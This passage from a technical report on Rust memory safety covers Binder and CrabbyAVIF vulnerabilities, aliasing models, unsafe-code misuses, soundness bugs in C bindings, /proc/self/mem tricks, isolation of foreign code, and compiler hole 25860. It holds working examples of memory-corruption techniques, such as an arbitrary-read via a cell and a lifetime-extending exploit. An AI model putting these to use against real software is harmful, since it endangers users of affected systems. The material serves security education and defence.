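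The one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for the AVIF image format, where unsafe code could write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it had a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code on the device remotely. Google found it before any public release.

The overflow would have been hard to exploit on most phones. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large allocations with guard pages, stretches of memory that the program may not touch. The overflow ran into one of these pages and crashed the program before it could corrupt anything. The crash helped Google find the bug, but the crash report did not make clear that an overflow had caused it, which slowed the diagnosis. Not every manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google is still trying to make it mandatory.

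Google gave the flaw a CVE number so that the fix would get high priority. If only flaws in released software counted, Android's Rust code would have had a vulnerability density of zero.

### The Binder driver in Linux

Rust code in the Linux kernel received its first CVE on 16 December 2025. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that carries messages between processes on Android.

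For each object that processes share through it, the driver keeps a list of requests for notification when the object's owner dies. Each entry holds pointers to the entries before and after it. Removing an entry changes its neighbours' pointers, so no other thread may be working on them at that moment. NVD's *CVE-2025-68260 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, shows the line that does this:

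```rust
unsafe { node_inner.death_list.remove(self) };
```

The call is legal if the entry is in this list, which the calling thread has locked, or in no list. According to a comment above the line, one of these must be true because the driver never puts an entry into another object's list.

The function that runs when an object goes away, `Node::release`, made this false. As Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) sets out, it worked in four steps:

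1. Lock the list.
2. Move all its entries to a temporary list.
3. Unlock the original list.
4. Go through the temporary list.

After the third step, another thread could lock the original list and call `remove` on an entry that was now in the temporary list. Both threads then changed the same pointers at the same time. The kernel later followed a corrupted pointer and crashed.

The comment was correct that no entry ever went into another object's list, but its author had overlooked the temporary list. A reviewer who read only the unsafe line and its comment would probably have accepted both. The developers fixed the bug by changing `Node::release` to take entries directly off the original list.

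Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh (2025), announced the CVE and stressed that the bug only caused a crash and that attackers could not exploit the corruption. The kernel team issued 159 other CVEs that day for fixes in C code. One reply to the announcement blamed the design of `remove`, whose safety contract depends on what happens to other lists. The kernel's programmers chose that contract, which Rust did not require. The criticism is fair, though such a contract is hard to avoid for a linked list whose entries several threads can access.

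The kernel has far more C than Rust, so the figure of 159 to 1 is not a failure rate. When asked why there had been so few CVEs for Rust code, gregkh (2025) guessed in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* that not much of it had been in use.

More faults soon followed. GCVE's *rust_binder* (2026) records one in January, which the developers fixed by removing a call that took a lock. In February, Ryhl (2026) fixed a more serious fault in *rust_binder*. The driver looked up a region of a process's memory by its address without checking that it was still the same region. If the process had closed the region and opened another at the same address, the driver could place its pages there, and the process could then write to pages that should have been read-only. The C version of Binder already had an equivalent check.

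Write access to those pages was meant to be harmless on its own. But the driver also copied part of each message into the receiving process's memory and later read it back, assuming the receiver could not have changed it. OSV's *rust_binder* rates this second flaw 7.8 out of 10. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434*, the first flaw could let a local attacker gain higher privileges if combined with another vulnerability. A later reference-counting error scored 8.8, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64467*, and an ordinary process with access to Binder could trigger it without winning a race. The mild result of the first CVE therefore did not predict the severity of later ones. Not all of these flaws are failures of memory safety in Rust's sense, since programmers in any language can mistakenly trust data that another process may have changed.

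The people who wrote all this code were trying to get it right. The Binder comment was an honest attempt to explain to reviewers why the line was safe, and Android's low figures partly reflect developers and reviewers working towards the same goal. These are accident rates, and they don't directly estimate how often someone could get a deliberate hole past review.

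## Interior mutability and the aliasing rules

Most of the faults described so far involve using memory that a program has freed, never allocated or never initialised. Unsafe code can also cause undefined behaviour by writing a valid value to memory the program owns while a shared reference to that memory is still in use.

Unsafe code must follow the borrowing rules too, but there the programmer has to enforce them. Data behind a live shared reference must not change unless it is inside an `UnsafeCell`, and the Rust Project counts a write as a change even if it stores the value already there. While a mutable reference is live, only pointers derived from it may read or write its data. These are called Rust's aliasing rules because two pointers to the same memory are known as aliases.

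### What the compiler gains from the rule

The following function reads a number, calls a function it knows nothing about, and reads the number again:

```rust
fn thirds(x: &i32, f: impl FnOnce(&i32)) -> (i32, i32) {
    let before = *x / 3;
    f(x);
    let after = *x / 3;
    (before, after)
}
```

A C compiler would usually have to keep both reads, because `f` might change the number. In Rust, `f` is not allowed to change it, so the compiler can drop the second read and the second division and return `before` twice, without looking at the code of `f`.

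Unsafe code can break this assumption:

```rust
fn overwrite(p: *const i32) {
    unsafe { *p.cast_mut() = 15 };
}

let n = 6;
let pair = thirds(&n, |r| overwrite(r));
```

`pair` is (2, 5) if the compiler translates `thirds` literally, and (2, 2) if it drops the second read. *Stacked Borrows* (Jung, Dang and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar program to show why the language has to forbid the write, since the optimisation would otherwise change the result of a legal program.

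A wrong third is a mild consequence, but the same assumption also lets the compiler remove safety checks:

```rust
fn pick(table: &[u8], i: &usize, log: impl Fn(&usize)) -> u8 {
    if *i >= table.len() {
        return 0;
    }
    log(i);
    table[*i]
}
```

`pick` is safe code, and the indexing on its last line normally includes a bounds check. The compiler may remove that check because the function has already compared the index with the length. It may also read `*i` from memory again after the call to avoid keeping the old value in a register. Jung, Dang and colleagues want the rules to permit moving reads this way. If `log` uses unsafe code to change the index from 3 to 5000, `pick` can read far outside the table.

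### UnsafeCell and the types built on it

Some programs need to change shared data. For example, a shared pointer has to update its count of copies, and a cache has to store a result during what callers see as a read. Rust calls this interior mutability. According to the *Interior mutability* chapter of the Rust reference, `UnsafeCell` is the only permitted way to do it.

An `UnsafeCell<T>` has the same memory layout as a plain `T`, but the compiler does not assume that its contents stay the same behind a shared reference. Its `get` method returns a raw pointer to the contents. Rust's official *UnsafeCell* documentation warns that the type does not prevent data races and that mutable references must still be unique, including mutable references to an `UnsafeCell`. The exception for shared references covers only the bytes inside the cell, so in a pair of a plain integer and a cell, the integer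 must still not change behind a shared reference.

The standard library builds several safe types on `UnsafeCell`, each with its own way of preventing misuse:

- `Cell` moves or copies whole values in and out, and does not let safe code borrow the contents through a shared reference. The compiler rejects any attempt to share a `Cell` between threads.
- `RefCell` does hand out references, but counts them while the program runs. A request for a mutable reference fails if any other reference exists, and a request for a shared one fails if a mutable one exists. The usual result of a failed request is a panic.
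- `Mutex` makes each thread wait until no other thread holds the lock. Its guard releases the lock when the program drops it.
- Atomic types such as `AtomicU32` hold one small value. Threads read and change it only through operations that no other thread can observe half finished.

`Cell` must also restrict its `get` method, which copies the value out and leaves the original in place, to types that implement the `Copy` trait, such as integers. Calling `get` on a string would cause a double free. *Mutation* (2019) builds a type like `Cell` from `UnsafeCell` and concludes that `get` and `set` are sound as long as `get` has this restriction and threads cannot share the cell.

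The ban on references to a cell's contents may look excessive for a type that only one thread can use. Suppose `Cell` had a method `peek` that returned a shared reference to its contents:

```rust
enum Slot {
    Text(String),
    Number(u64),
}

fn attack(cell: &Cell<Slot>) {
    if let Slot::Text(s) = cell.peek() {
        cell.set(Slot::Number(0x4141_4141));
        println!("{s}");
    }
}
```

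A `Slot` holds either a string or a number in the same memory. `s` refers to the string's pointer and length. The call to `set` frees the text and writes a number into the memory that held the pointer and length, but the compiler still treats `s` as a reference to a string. If the number overwrites the text's address, `println!` prints whatever is at address 0x41414141. An attacker who chooses the number could read any memory in the program, even though `attack` contains no `unsafe`.

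With a `RefCell`, the program would panic before overwriting the string, because `RefCell` counts references and one to the string would still exist. `Cell` avoids the overhead of counting by never creating such a reference. Jung, Dang and colleagues write that most of the hard problems of shared mutation disappear when there are no pointers into the cell.

### Four misuses

The simplest misuse is to turn a shared reference into a mutable one. The compiler now reports a direct cast as an error by default. According to the error message in Rust's compiler tests, the cast is undefined behaviour "even if the reference is unused". The check does not follow pointers between functions, so the compiler still accepts `overwrite`, which receives a raw pointer and has no way to check its origin.

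Another misuse is to change a field through a shared reference without putting the field in a cell:

```rust
pub struct Page {
    views: u32,
}

impl Page {
    pub fn view(&self) {
        let p = &raw const self.views;
        unsafe { *p.cast_mut() += 1 };
    }
}
```

The pointer is valid, and the addition works in a simple test. But code that reads `views`, calls `view` and reads `views` again may get the old number both times. If the field were a `Cell<u32>`, the method would need no unsafe code. *Tree Borrows* (Villani, Hostert and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this kind in `deno_core`, a crate for running JavaScript, where a type lacked the marking for interior mutability. The maintainers accepted a fix that changed about 30 lines.

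A programmer cannot always add an `UnsafeCell` to existing data by casting a pointer, because the cell can change the data's layout. On a 64-bit machine, Rust stores an optional non-null pointer in eight bytes, using address zero to mean that there is no pointer. If the pointer is inside an `UnsafeCell`, the compiler does not use address zero this way, and the optional value takes 16 bytes. After a cast from the first type to the second, the pointer would cover eight bytes past the end of the original value.

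The third misuse concerns locks. Here is part of a home-made one:

```rust
pub struct Guard<'a, T> {
    lock: &'a Lock<T>,
}

impl<'a, T> Guard<'a, T> {
    pub fn data(&self) -> &'a mut T {
        unsafe { &mut *self.lock.cell.get() }
    }
}
```

The lifetime `'a` belongs to the borrow of the lock, which may last much longer than the guard. A caller can keep the result of `data`, drop the guard and go on writing after another thread has taken the lock. The caller can also call `data` twice and hold two mutable references at once. The signature `fn data(&mut self) -> &mut T` fixes both problems by limiting the result to one mutable borrow of the guard. Rust's documentation of `UnsafeCell` gives the general rule that once code creates a reference with a lifetime, no access to the data may conflict with that reference until the lifetime ends.

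Finally, an author can wrongly declare a cell type shareable between threads. `UnsafeCell` is not `Sync`, so this takes an explicit `unsafe impl Sync`. If a type that works like `Cell` has that line, one thread can copy a value out while another is halfway through replacing it. With an enum, the copy may combine the label of one variant with the contents of another. The program could then use a number as an address, as in `attack`.

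### Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

These misuses break rules that nobody seriously disputes, but many details are still undecided. The final rules need to allow all safe code, forbid enough unsafe code to justify the compiler's optimisations, and leave programmers a realistic chance of writing correct unsafe code.

Researchers have proposed two detailed sets of rules, Stacked Borrows and its successor Tree Borrows. *From Stacks to Trees* (2023) presents both as ways to learn about the trade-offs before Rust chooses an official model. Both sets of rules work like a borrow checker that runs during execution, but neither uses lifetimes, which the compiler infers and then erases before it optimises the program.

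Both models distinguish references by their origin as well as their address. The compiler already does something similar. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a pointer to a variable `y` and adds the distance from `y` to another variable, `x`, so that the result has the same address as `x`. The program writes 2 through this pointer and then reads `x`. With optimisation in Rust 1.88, the read does not return 2, because the compiler assumed that a pointer derived from `y` could not change `x`.

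Stacked Borrows keeps a stack of entries for each byte of memory, showing which references may access it. A new reference normally goes on top. A write through an older reference removes everything above it, and any later use of a removed reference is undefined behaviour. Reads remove less, so several shared references can coexist. The entry for an ordinary shared reference permits only reading, so `overwrite` has undefined behaviour when it writes the 15.

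Tree Borrows arranges references in a tree, in which each is a child of the reference or variable it came from. Each reference also has a state for each byte:

- A mutable reference starts as Reserved. It can read, and other pointers may read too.
- Its first write makes it Unique.
- If a pointer that does not derive from it then reads the byte, the reference becomes Frozen and can only read.
- If such a pointer writes the byte, the reference becomes Disabled and may not access it at all.

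An ordinary shared reference starts as Frozen, so `overwrite` is undefined behaviour under this model too. The model also has rules for function arguments, which must stay valid for the whole call, and for references to cells, which allow shared writing.

The two models disagree about this program:

```rust
let mut v = [0u8, 0];
let p = &mut v[0] as *mut u8;
unsafe { *p.add(1) = 1 };
```

Suppose a program borrows the first element of a byte array, converts the reference to a raw pointer, advances it by one element and writes to the second. Although the memory exists and nothing else is using it, this is undefined behaviour under Stacked Borrows, because a pointer derived from a reference to one byte may access only that byte. Tree Borrows allows the write because it does not fix the range when the program creates the reference. The pointer is also Reserved for the second byte, and the write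 makes it Unique there. Villani and colleagues note that programmers coming from C routinely write such code and that its rejection regularly confuses them.

Tree Borrows is sometimes stricter than Stacked Borrows. Suppose a program writes to a variable through a raw pointer, reads the variable directly, and then writes through the pointer again. Tree Borrows forbids the second write because the direct read has frozen the pointer. Stacked Borrows permits it, though Villani and colleagues suspect this is an accident of a special rule for raw pointers.

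The paper "Tree Borrows" measures how much existing code each model would forbid by running the tests of the 30,000 most downloaded crates in Miri. Of about 675,000 tests, 460,182 passed with the aliasing checks switched off. Of those, 6,568 broke the rules of Stacked Borrows and 3,023 broke the rules of Tree Borrows, which is 54% fewer. Only 31 tests, from 12 crates, passed under Stacked Borrows but broke the rules of Tree Borrows.

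The comparison is, if anything, unfair to Tree Borrows, because some developers had already used Miri to make their code comply with Stacked Borrows. It covers only the code paths the tests executed and leaves out tests that call C code. The failure rates of 1.4% and 0.7% also understate how often unsafe code breaks the rules, because most crates contain no unsafe code. According to Villani and colleagues, *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) also supports their conclusion that Tree Borrows permits more real code than Stacked Borrows.

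The additional freedom that Tree Borrows gives programs rules out some optimisations. The compiler may not insert a write through a mutable reference before the program's own first write through it. But it may swap two neighbouring reads, which Stacked Borrows does not always allow. According to Villani and colleagues, Tree Borrows supports every aliasing optimisation they know the compiler performs.

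### Violations without a present effect

A program can break one of these models and still work correctly with every current compiler. People disagree about whether that is a bug.

Jung, Dang and colleagues give the example of a function that writes 42 through one mutable reference and 13 through another, then reads through the first. Mutable references are supposed to be unique, so the compiler may return 42 without reading. In the example, unsafe code passes the function two references to the same number. With Rust 1.35 (2019), the function returned 13, as the programmer would have expected, even with optimisation on. By 2025, the compiler did perform this optimisation, according to Villani and colleagues. A program that relied on the old result could therefore break after a compiler upgrade, with no change to its source.

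This is the main argument for treating every violation as a bug. When Jung, Dang and colleagues ran much of the standard library's test suite under Stacked Borrows, they found a few violations, and the library's developers accepted almost all of them as bugs and fixed them. The maintainers of `moka` and three other crates likewise accepted fixes for code that violated only Tree Borrows, although neither model is official.

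The opposing argument is that programmers cannot violate aliasing rules that have not been settled. *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* (2026) describes the current rules as stricter than the final ones will be. Of the 6,568 tests that broke Stacked Borrows, 3,564 passed under Tree Borrows, so a programmer who rewrote such code in 2020 may have changed code that the final rules will allow. The official description of Rust's *Miri* checker still labels its aliasing checks experimental. There is also little evidence of harm so far. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* notes that very few studies have found bugs that meaningfully involve the aliasing model, though researchers have had suitable tools for only a few years.

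Miri's developers take a position between these two. They aim to report what they call de-facto undefined behaviour, which is anything today's compiler could already treat as undefined. According to *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025), if a program passes, today's compiler should translate it correctly, but it might have undefined behaviour under later rules. A pass covers only the execution that Miri ran.

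Aliasing rules that are too strict can cause problems, as they have in C. The C standard lets compilers assume that pointers to different types, such as an integer and a floating-point number, do not refer to the same memory. So much existing code breaks this rule that the Linux kernel and many other large programs are compiled with the optimisation turned off. Rust programmers are better off because they can avoid most of the restrictions by using raw pointers throughout, with no loss of speed. But if the final rules forbid common patterns, Rust's developers will also have to either break programs or give up optimisations.

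Changing plain data behind a live shared reference is a bug regardless of what the compiler does with it today, because both models and the language reference forbid it. Only the older model forbids the write to the second array element, and the documentation for *BorrowSanitizer*, an accepted Rust project goal for 2026, already describes Tree Borrows as Rust's latest aliasing model. A security advisory for that write would be excessive, but the code is still worth rewriting to use a pointer taken from the whole array, which is legal under both models and usually adds no overhead.

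## Calls into foreign code and the operating system

The Rust compiler does not compile the C code that a Rust program calls, so it cannot check that code against Rust's aliasing rules or any others. Whoever writes the binding has to learn what the C library requires and express it in Rust types that the compiler can check.

### How a binding is built

Programmers usually write a binding as two crates. One of them, whose name by convention ends in `-sys`, only declares the C functions and types. A tool called bindgen can generate these declarations from the C library's header files. Here is one for libssh2, a C library for logging in to remote machines:

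```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn libssh2_userauth_list(
        session: *mut LIBSSH2_SESSION,
        username: *const c_char,
        username_len: c_uint,
    ) -> *mut c_char;
}
```

This function queries a server for the login methods it accepts, such as passwords or keys, and returns them as text. The declaration specifies how to make the call, but not how to use the result safely. The returned pointer may be null, and it may point to one character or to many. The caller may have to free the memory or may be forbidden to, and the memory may stay valid for the whole session or only until the next call. C types cannot express any of this, so a programmer has to find it in the documentation or work it out from the library's source.

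The other crate is the safe wrapper, in which the author turns each of these rules into a type. If the caller must free an object, the wrapper returns a type whose clean-up code calls the library's own function for freeing it. If a pointer becomes invalid when some object is destroyed, the wrapper returns a reference with a lifetime tied to that object. If threads must not share an object, its type must not be `Sync`.

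*Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rust's standard pointer types rarely fit C objects. `Box`, the usual pointer to memory that a program owns, frees that memory with Rust's allocator instead of the library's own routine. It also lets Rust code take references to memory that C may still be changing. `Arc`, the version of `Rc` that threads can share, keeps its own reference count, although many C objects already contain one. In some libraries, a flag set at run time determines whether the caller owns an object. Developers in *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* typically avoided turning foreign pointers into references because lifetimes for foreign code were difficult to work out by hand.

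Programmers have written most safe bindings by hand, often over years, and many bindings still cover only part of the C library they wrap. Crustify automates this work with language-model agents. It wrapped about 42% of the public interfaces of two large C libraries, libgit2 and ffmpeg, in 52 and 59 hours respectively. Its building blocks never create a Rust reference to memory that C might also use. Even so, its reviewing agents found and fixed 21 defects in the new bindings that let Rust code cause undefined behaviour.

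### A use after free in ssh2

The crate `ssh2` is a safe wrapper around libssh2. Suppose a program has connected to a server and then runs these lines:

```rust
let methods = session.auth_methods("root")?;
let again = session.auth_methods("root")?;
println!("{methods}");
```

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* uses a program like this one, with no `unsafe` code, to show a use-after-free in version 0.9.7 of the crate.

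On line 1, the wrapper calls the C function declared above. In the libssh2 source code, this function stores the server's reply in a buffer belonging to the session, moves the list of methods to the start of that buffer and returns a pointer to it. The wrapper turns the pointer into a string reference, `methods`.

Line 2 calls the C function again. Before sending its request, the function frees any buffer the session still has from an earlier call, which leaves `methods` pointing to freed memory. It then stores the new reply in a new buffer.

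Line 3 reads the freed memory. If the allocator has put the new reply at the old address, the program prints the right list and nobody notices the bug. Otherwise it prints whatever is at that address.

The borrow checker permits all this because of the method's signature, which docs.rs' *ssh2 0.9.5* gives as:

```rust
pub fn auth_methods(&self, username: &str) -> Result<&str, Error>
```

Because the signature has no explicit lifetimes, Rust ties the returned reference to `self`, the session. The borrow checker treats the text as valid for as long as the session stays borrowed. The call on line 2 needs only another shared reference to the session, and Rust allows any number of those at once. That call changes the session, but its signature doesn't show this.

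The author could not have learned the rule from the C manual. libssh2's page for the function covers ownership only by stating that the list is "internally managed by libssh2", and it does not explain when the library frees it. PHP's binding to the same function once had the opposite fault. A user reported that it freed the buffer itself, although the buffer belongs to libssh2 (piopawlu, 2009, *Static buffer is freed when using ssh2_auth_none, causing memory corruption*).

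Changing one word of the Rust signature makes the compiler reject the program:

```rust
pub fn auth_methods(&mut self, username: &str) -> Result<&str, Error>
```

`methods` would now hold a mutable borrow of the session until line 3, so line 2 could not borrow the session again. This is not a complete fix, however. A program can clone an `ssh2` session, and the clone is another handle to the same C session. Calling `auth_methods` on the clone would still free the buffer. Returning an owned string prevents both versions of the bug:

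```rust
pub fn auth_methods(&self, username: &str) -> Result<String, Error>
```

The wrapper would copy the text while it still holds the session's lock, and no later call could affect the copy. This takes one small allocation in a function that waits for a network reply anyway. The change would force some users of the crate to edit their code. The issue was still open on 25 November 2026.

The crate's method for reading the server's login banner has the same weakness. It returns a reference to the banner text, and a later call to `auth_methods` frees that text if the server sends a new banner.

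### Nine ways to break the rules

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* sorts undefined behaviour at this boundary into nine hazards, by the rule the code breaks. The table gives a simple example of each hazard and the hazard's share of the 213 bugs the study's agents found in widely used crates. Six of the bugs fit none of the nine hazards.

| Hazard | Example | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
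| Lifetimes | C frees a string while a Rust reference still points to it. | 56 |
| Callbacks and re-entrancy | C calls a Rust function after the program has freed the data that the function uses. | 11 |
| Threads | The binding lets two threads use a C object that has no lock. | 24 |
| Aliasing | C writes through a pointer that the binding made from a shared reference. | 16 |
| Untrusted values | C returns a length of 4,096 for a 100-byte buffer, and the binding does not check it. | 65 |
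| Ownership | Rust and C both free the same object. | 8 |
| Integers | C returns −1 to signal an error, and the binding converts it to an enormous unsigned length. | 11 |
| Layout | The Rust declaration of a C structure omits a field, so Rust reads the later fields from the wrong places. | 9 |
| Unsafe APIs | An unsafe function takes ownership of an object but its safety contract omits this, so a caller who follows the contract frees the object twice. | 7 |

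Lifetime bugs also arise when C keeps a pointer to something that Rust frees. In the `openssl` crate, the `init` method lends a certificate to a verification context while running a function supplied by the caller. OpenSSL stored a raw pointer to the certificate, and the clean-up at the end of `init` left that pointer in place. Another method, `verify_cert`, was documented as working only during a call to `init`, but the compiler did not enforce this. If a program dropped the certificate and then called `verify_cert`, OpenSSL wrote to freed memory. The crate now clears the pointer, so a late call returns an error.

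Callbacks are harder to write because several rules apply at once. Some SSH servers ask the user a series of questions, and libssh2 calls a function in the program to get the answers. A panic in that function must not unwind into C, which has no clean-up code for Rust to run. The `ssh2` crate therefore runs the whole function inside `catch_unwind`, which stops the panic. libssh2 later frees the answers itself, so the crate allocates them with C's `malloc` instead of Rust's allocator.

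In version 0.9.5, the same function checks for a null pointer before reading the username but fails to check before reading the text of each question. A Rust reference must never be null, even if the text is empty. The study lists a null pointer from an empty question among its open reports for `ssh2`.

Since version 1.81, Rust stops the whole program when a panic would leave an ordinary `extern "C"` function. This prevents undefined behaviour, but it also lets one panic crash a server. A binding can opt out and let panics continue into foreign code. The maintainers of `mlua`, a binding to the language Lua, have fixed a bug in which a panic unwound through Lua's C code. A callback can also cause memory errors without panicking, by using an object that the C code is still using. The study reports a use after free of this kind in `curl`, the binding to the download library libcurl.

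The thread hazard came from a single false declaration in the `git2` crate. By default, libgit2 does not allow several threads to use the same object at once. The crate followed this rule for repositories, which could move to another thread but not be shared. A diff, which lists the changes between two versions of some files, keeps a pointer to its repository and reads from it. The crate declared that a diff could also move between threads, so safe code could use the repository on one thread and its diff on another. A race detector reported the conflict in all ten runs of a test program, which otherwise finished normally. The maintainers removed the declaration.

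Declarations that a foreign type is thread-safe are difficult to get right because Rust attaches thread safety to a whole type. A participant in *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* pointed out that in C and C++, some methods of a type may be safe to call from several threads while others are not.

A binding that accurately copies a foreign header can still be wrong, because the header itself can be wrong. V8, Google's JavaScript engine, declares that its function for running a regular expression returns either an object or nothing. If the pattern does not match, the function returns JavaScript's null value, which is not an object. The `v8` crate follows the declaration, so it gives safe code an object handle that holds null. Calling an object method on that handle crashes the program. According to a comment in V8's source, the declared type cannot legally hold null.

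These counts can't be used to rank the dangers for Rust code in general, because the study covered popular crates and counted the bugs its agents found. Most of the bugs occur only when a program uses the binding in an unusual way, but some do not require this. For example, in `gitui`, a program for managing code repositories, a malformed repository file can trigger an out-of-bounds read through `git2`. The aliasing bugs are the least urgent because they do not corrupt memory with current compilers.

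*A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* ran the existing tests of 957 libraries that call foreign code and found 46 cases of undefined or undesirable behaviour in 37 of them. This is probably an undercount, because a library's own tests mostly use it as its author intended. The `ssh2` bug, for example, appears only if a caller keeps an old result.

### Writing to memory through a file

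Calls to the operating system are foreign calls too, and their bindings have the same kinds of bugs. The agents found 14 such bugs in `nix`, a crate that wraps Unix system calls. Even when every binding is correct, safe code can corrupt memory by writing to the Linux file `/proc/self/mem`.

The joke crate `totally-safe-transmute` offers a safe function that reinterprets a value of any type as any other type, which normally requires `unsafe`. RustSec's *totally-safe-transmute allows transmuting any type to any other type in safe Rust* (2025) explains that the function accesses the program's memory as a file to change an enum's tag, which records the variant it holds. Suppose the enum can hold either a number or a string reference. The function stores a number in it, finds the enum's address and opens `/proc/self/mem`. It then overwrites the tag for "number" with the tag for "string reference".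 When the program next reads the enum, it treats the number as an address.

This is a hole in Rust under a literal reading of the definition of soundness. Safe code causes undefined behaviour using only the standard library's file functions, so those functions are unsound. The forum post *Proposal to organize bounty for Linux kernel patch* argues that the only honest response would be to mark `File::open` as unsafe. The poster accepts that this would be difficult in practice and instead proposes paying for a kernel patch that restricts access to the file. RustSec also calls the problem a known soundness issue, but says it will never be fixed.

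Another possibility is to treat it as a bug in the crate. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'soundness-hole'* lists `totally-safe-transmute` as unsound, along with `cve-rs` and `totally-safe`. The label usefully warns potential users of the crate, which does offer an unsound function. It does not settle who is responsible, because Rust programmers normally hold the author of unsafe code responsible, and never a caller who writes only safe code. Removing the crate would also achieve little, since anybody can write the same few lines.

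The Rust Project treats the file as an outside entity that its guarantee does not cover. *TWiR quote of the week*, from the same forum, defends this with another example, a program that changes its own memory by sending a web request to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

The Project's position on `/proc/self/mem` is the most workable answer, but it does not exempt everything that happens through the operating system. Mapping a file, for example, makes its contents appear directly in a program's memory. Rust Digger's *safe mmap* describes a crate that marks the mapping of an arbitrary file as unsafe because the file may change. Another process can edit a mapped file in the course of ordinary work and accidentally change data behind a shared reference, whereas nobody is likely to write to `/proc/self/mem` by accident. Exempting `/proc/self/mem` therefore makes sense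 for a guarantee against mistakes, but a reviewer who suspects malice has to treat permission to open arbitrary files as permission to overwrite memory.

### Isolating foreign code

A C library runs with the same access to memory as the rest of the program, so a buffer overflow in the library can overwrite a Rust vector even if the binding is perfect. Isolation is meant to remove that access.

The oldest method is to run the library in a separate process. The operating system then prevents the library from accessing the Rust program's memory, and the Rust program can restart the library if it crashes. Each call requires the two processes to exchange messages, which involves switching between them and usually converting data to bytes and back. *Exploring the Environmental Benefits of In-Process Isolation for Software Resilience* (2023) mentions significant run-time overhead in an earlier system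 of this kind. However, the copying would prevent the `ssh2` bug, because a Rust program that received its list of login methods in a message would have its own copy.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, can isolate a C library within a single process. A WebAssembly program can read and write only a block of memory that its host provides, so an overflow in a library compiled to this format can damage only the library's own block. Compiling the library requires its source code, and the compiled code usually runs more slowly than native code. Pointers inside the block are offsets from its start, so the binding has to translate them and often copy the data.

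Processors can also enforce the separation. On some x86 chips, memory protection keys let a program switch access to regions of its memory on and off without calling the operating system each time. *Friend or Foe Inside?* (2023) presents SDRaD-FFI, which isolates C libraries inside a Rust process and lets the Rust code take an alternative action after a memory violation. SDRaD-FFI still has to pass arguments and results between Rust and C, and the paper compares the overhead of switching and converting data with that of separate processes.

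None of these methods checks whether the values that C returns are legal in Rust. Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues (2025) show in *Memory Safety is Merely Table Stakes* how this can defeat isolation. In their example, a C function returns a status, which Rust declares as an enum with the values 0, 1 and 2. The Rust program puts the status inside a larger enum with two variants. One contains the status and a reference to some bytes, and the other contains a pointer to a C string.

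To save space, the Rust compiler also uses the status field as the label for the larger enum, and a 3 there means that the enum contains a C string. In C, an enum is just an integer, so the function may legally return 3. The Rust program then treats the reference as a C string and may read past the end of the bytes while looking for the zero that ends every C string. This read happens in Rust code, which has full access to Rust's memory, so isolating the C library does not prevent it.

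Omniglot, a research system from the same group, combines memory isolation with checks on everything that crosses the boundary. It declares the C function as returning a plain integer, for which every value is legal. After the call, it converts the integer to the enum if the value is 0, 1 or 2, and otherwise returns an error. Rust code may follow a pointer into the library's memory only if the whole object lies inside that memory (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues, 2025, *Building Bridges*). Because any two pointers from C may refer to the same data, Omniglot also restricts the use of references to that data.

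Schuermann and colleagues tested Omniglot on Linux and in the Tock kernel, with libraries for tasks such as cryptography and image decoding. They measured an overhead of 0% to 3.4% compared with memory isolation alone. That is low for the extra protection, but it excludes the overhead of the isolation itself.

Memory protection keys restrict only the processor's ordinary reads and writes. A hostile library in the same process could still change protected memory by using a system call to write to `/proc/self/mem`, so a sandbox built on these keys also has to restrict the library's system calls. Checking values also wouldn't catch a cryptography library that reports a forged signature as valid, because "true" is a legal Boolean and Omniglot would pass it on.

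## Soundness bugs in the Rust compiler

A bug in the Rust compiler can let a program corrupt memory even if the program contains no unsafe code, calls no C library, never opens `/proc/self/mem` and uses only sound crates. A reviewer who searches for the `unsafe` keyword won't find the mistake, because it is in the compiler that checks the safe code.

Such holes exist at several stages of compilation. The rules for types and lifetimes may have a gap, the borrow checker may accept code that violates them, and the code generator may mistranslate a correct program.

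### A reference that never expires

The best-known hole is in the type system. It is number 25860 in the compiler's issue tracker and has been open since 28 May 2015, less than two weeks after the release of Rust 1.0.

The bug depends on a condition that programmers do not have to write down. The type `&'a &'b ()` is a reference with lifetime `'a` to a reference with lifetime `'b`. (`()` is Rust's empty value, used here because the contents do not matter.) The type makes sense only if `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`, since otherwise the outer reference could lead to an inner one that had expired. If a function takes an argument of this type, the compiler assumes that the condition holds and relies on it when checking the function's body.

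The following program exploits that assumption. It is the version that still compiled after a partial fix, with a few names changed for clarity:

```rust
fn foo<'a, 'b, T>(_nested: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T, _extra: &()) -> &'a T {
    v
}

fn bad<'short, T>(x: &'short T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'short T, &()) -> &'static T = foo;
    f(UNIT, x, &())
}

static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();
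```

`foo` returns its argument `v`, but with the lifetime `'a` instead of `'b`. Normally the compiler would reject this, because `'a` might be longer. It accepts `foo` because the first argument's type implies that `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`, so `foo` can only shorten the lifetime of `v`, which is safe. If a program calls `foo` directly, the compiler checks that `'b` does last at least as long as `'a` in that call.

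`bad` gets round that check:

1. It receives `x`, a reference with a short lifetime.
2. It converts `foo` to a function pointer, `f`. The type of a function pointer lists the arguments and the result but has no place for a condition on lifetimes, so the conversion drops the condition.
3. The compiler picks lifetimes for `foo` that fit the declared type of `f`. The result must be `&'static T`, where `'static` means the whole run of the program, so `'a` becomes `'static`. The second argument must be `&'short T`, so `'b` becomes `'short`. The dropped condition would now require `'short` to last until the program ends.
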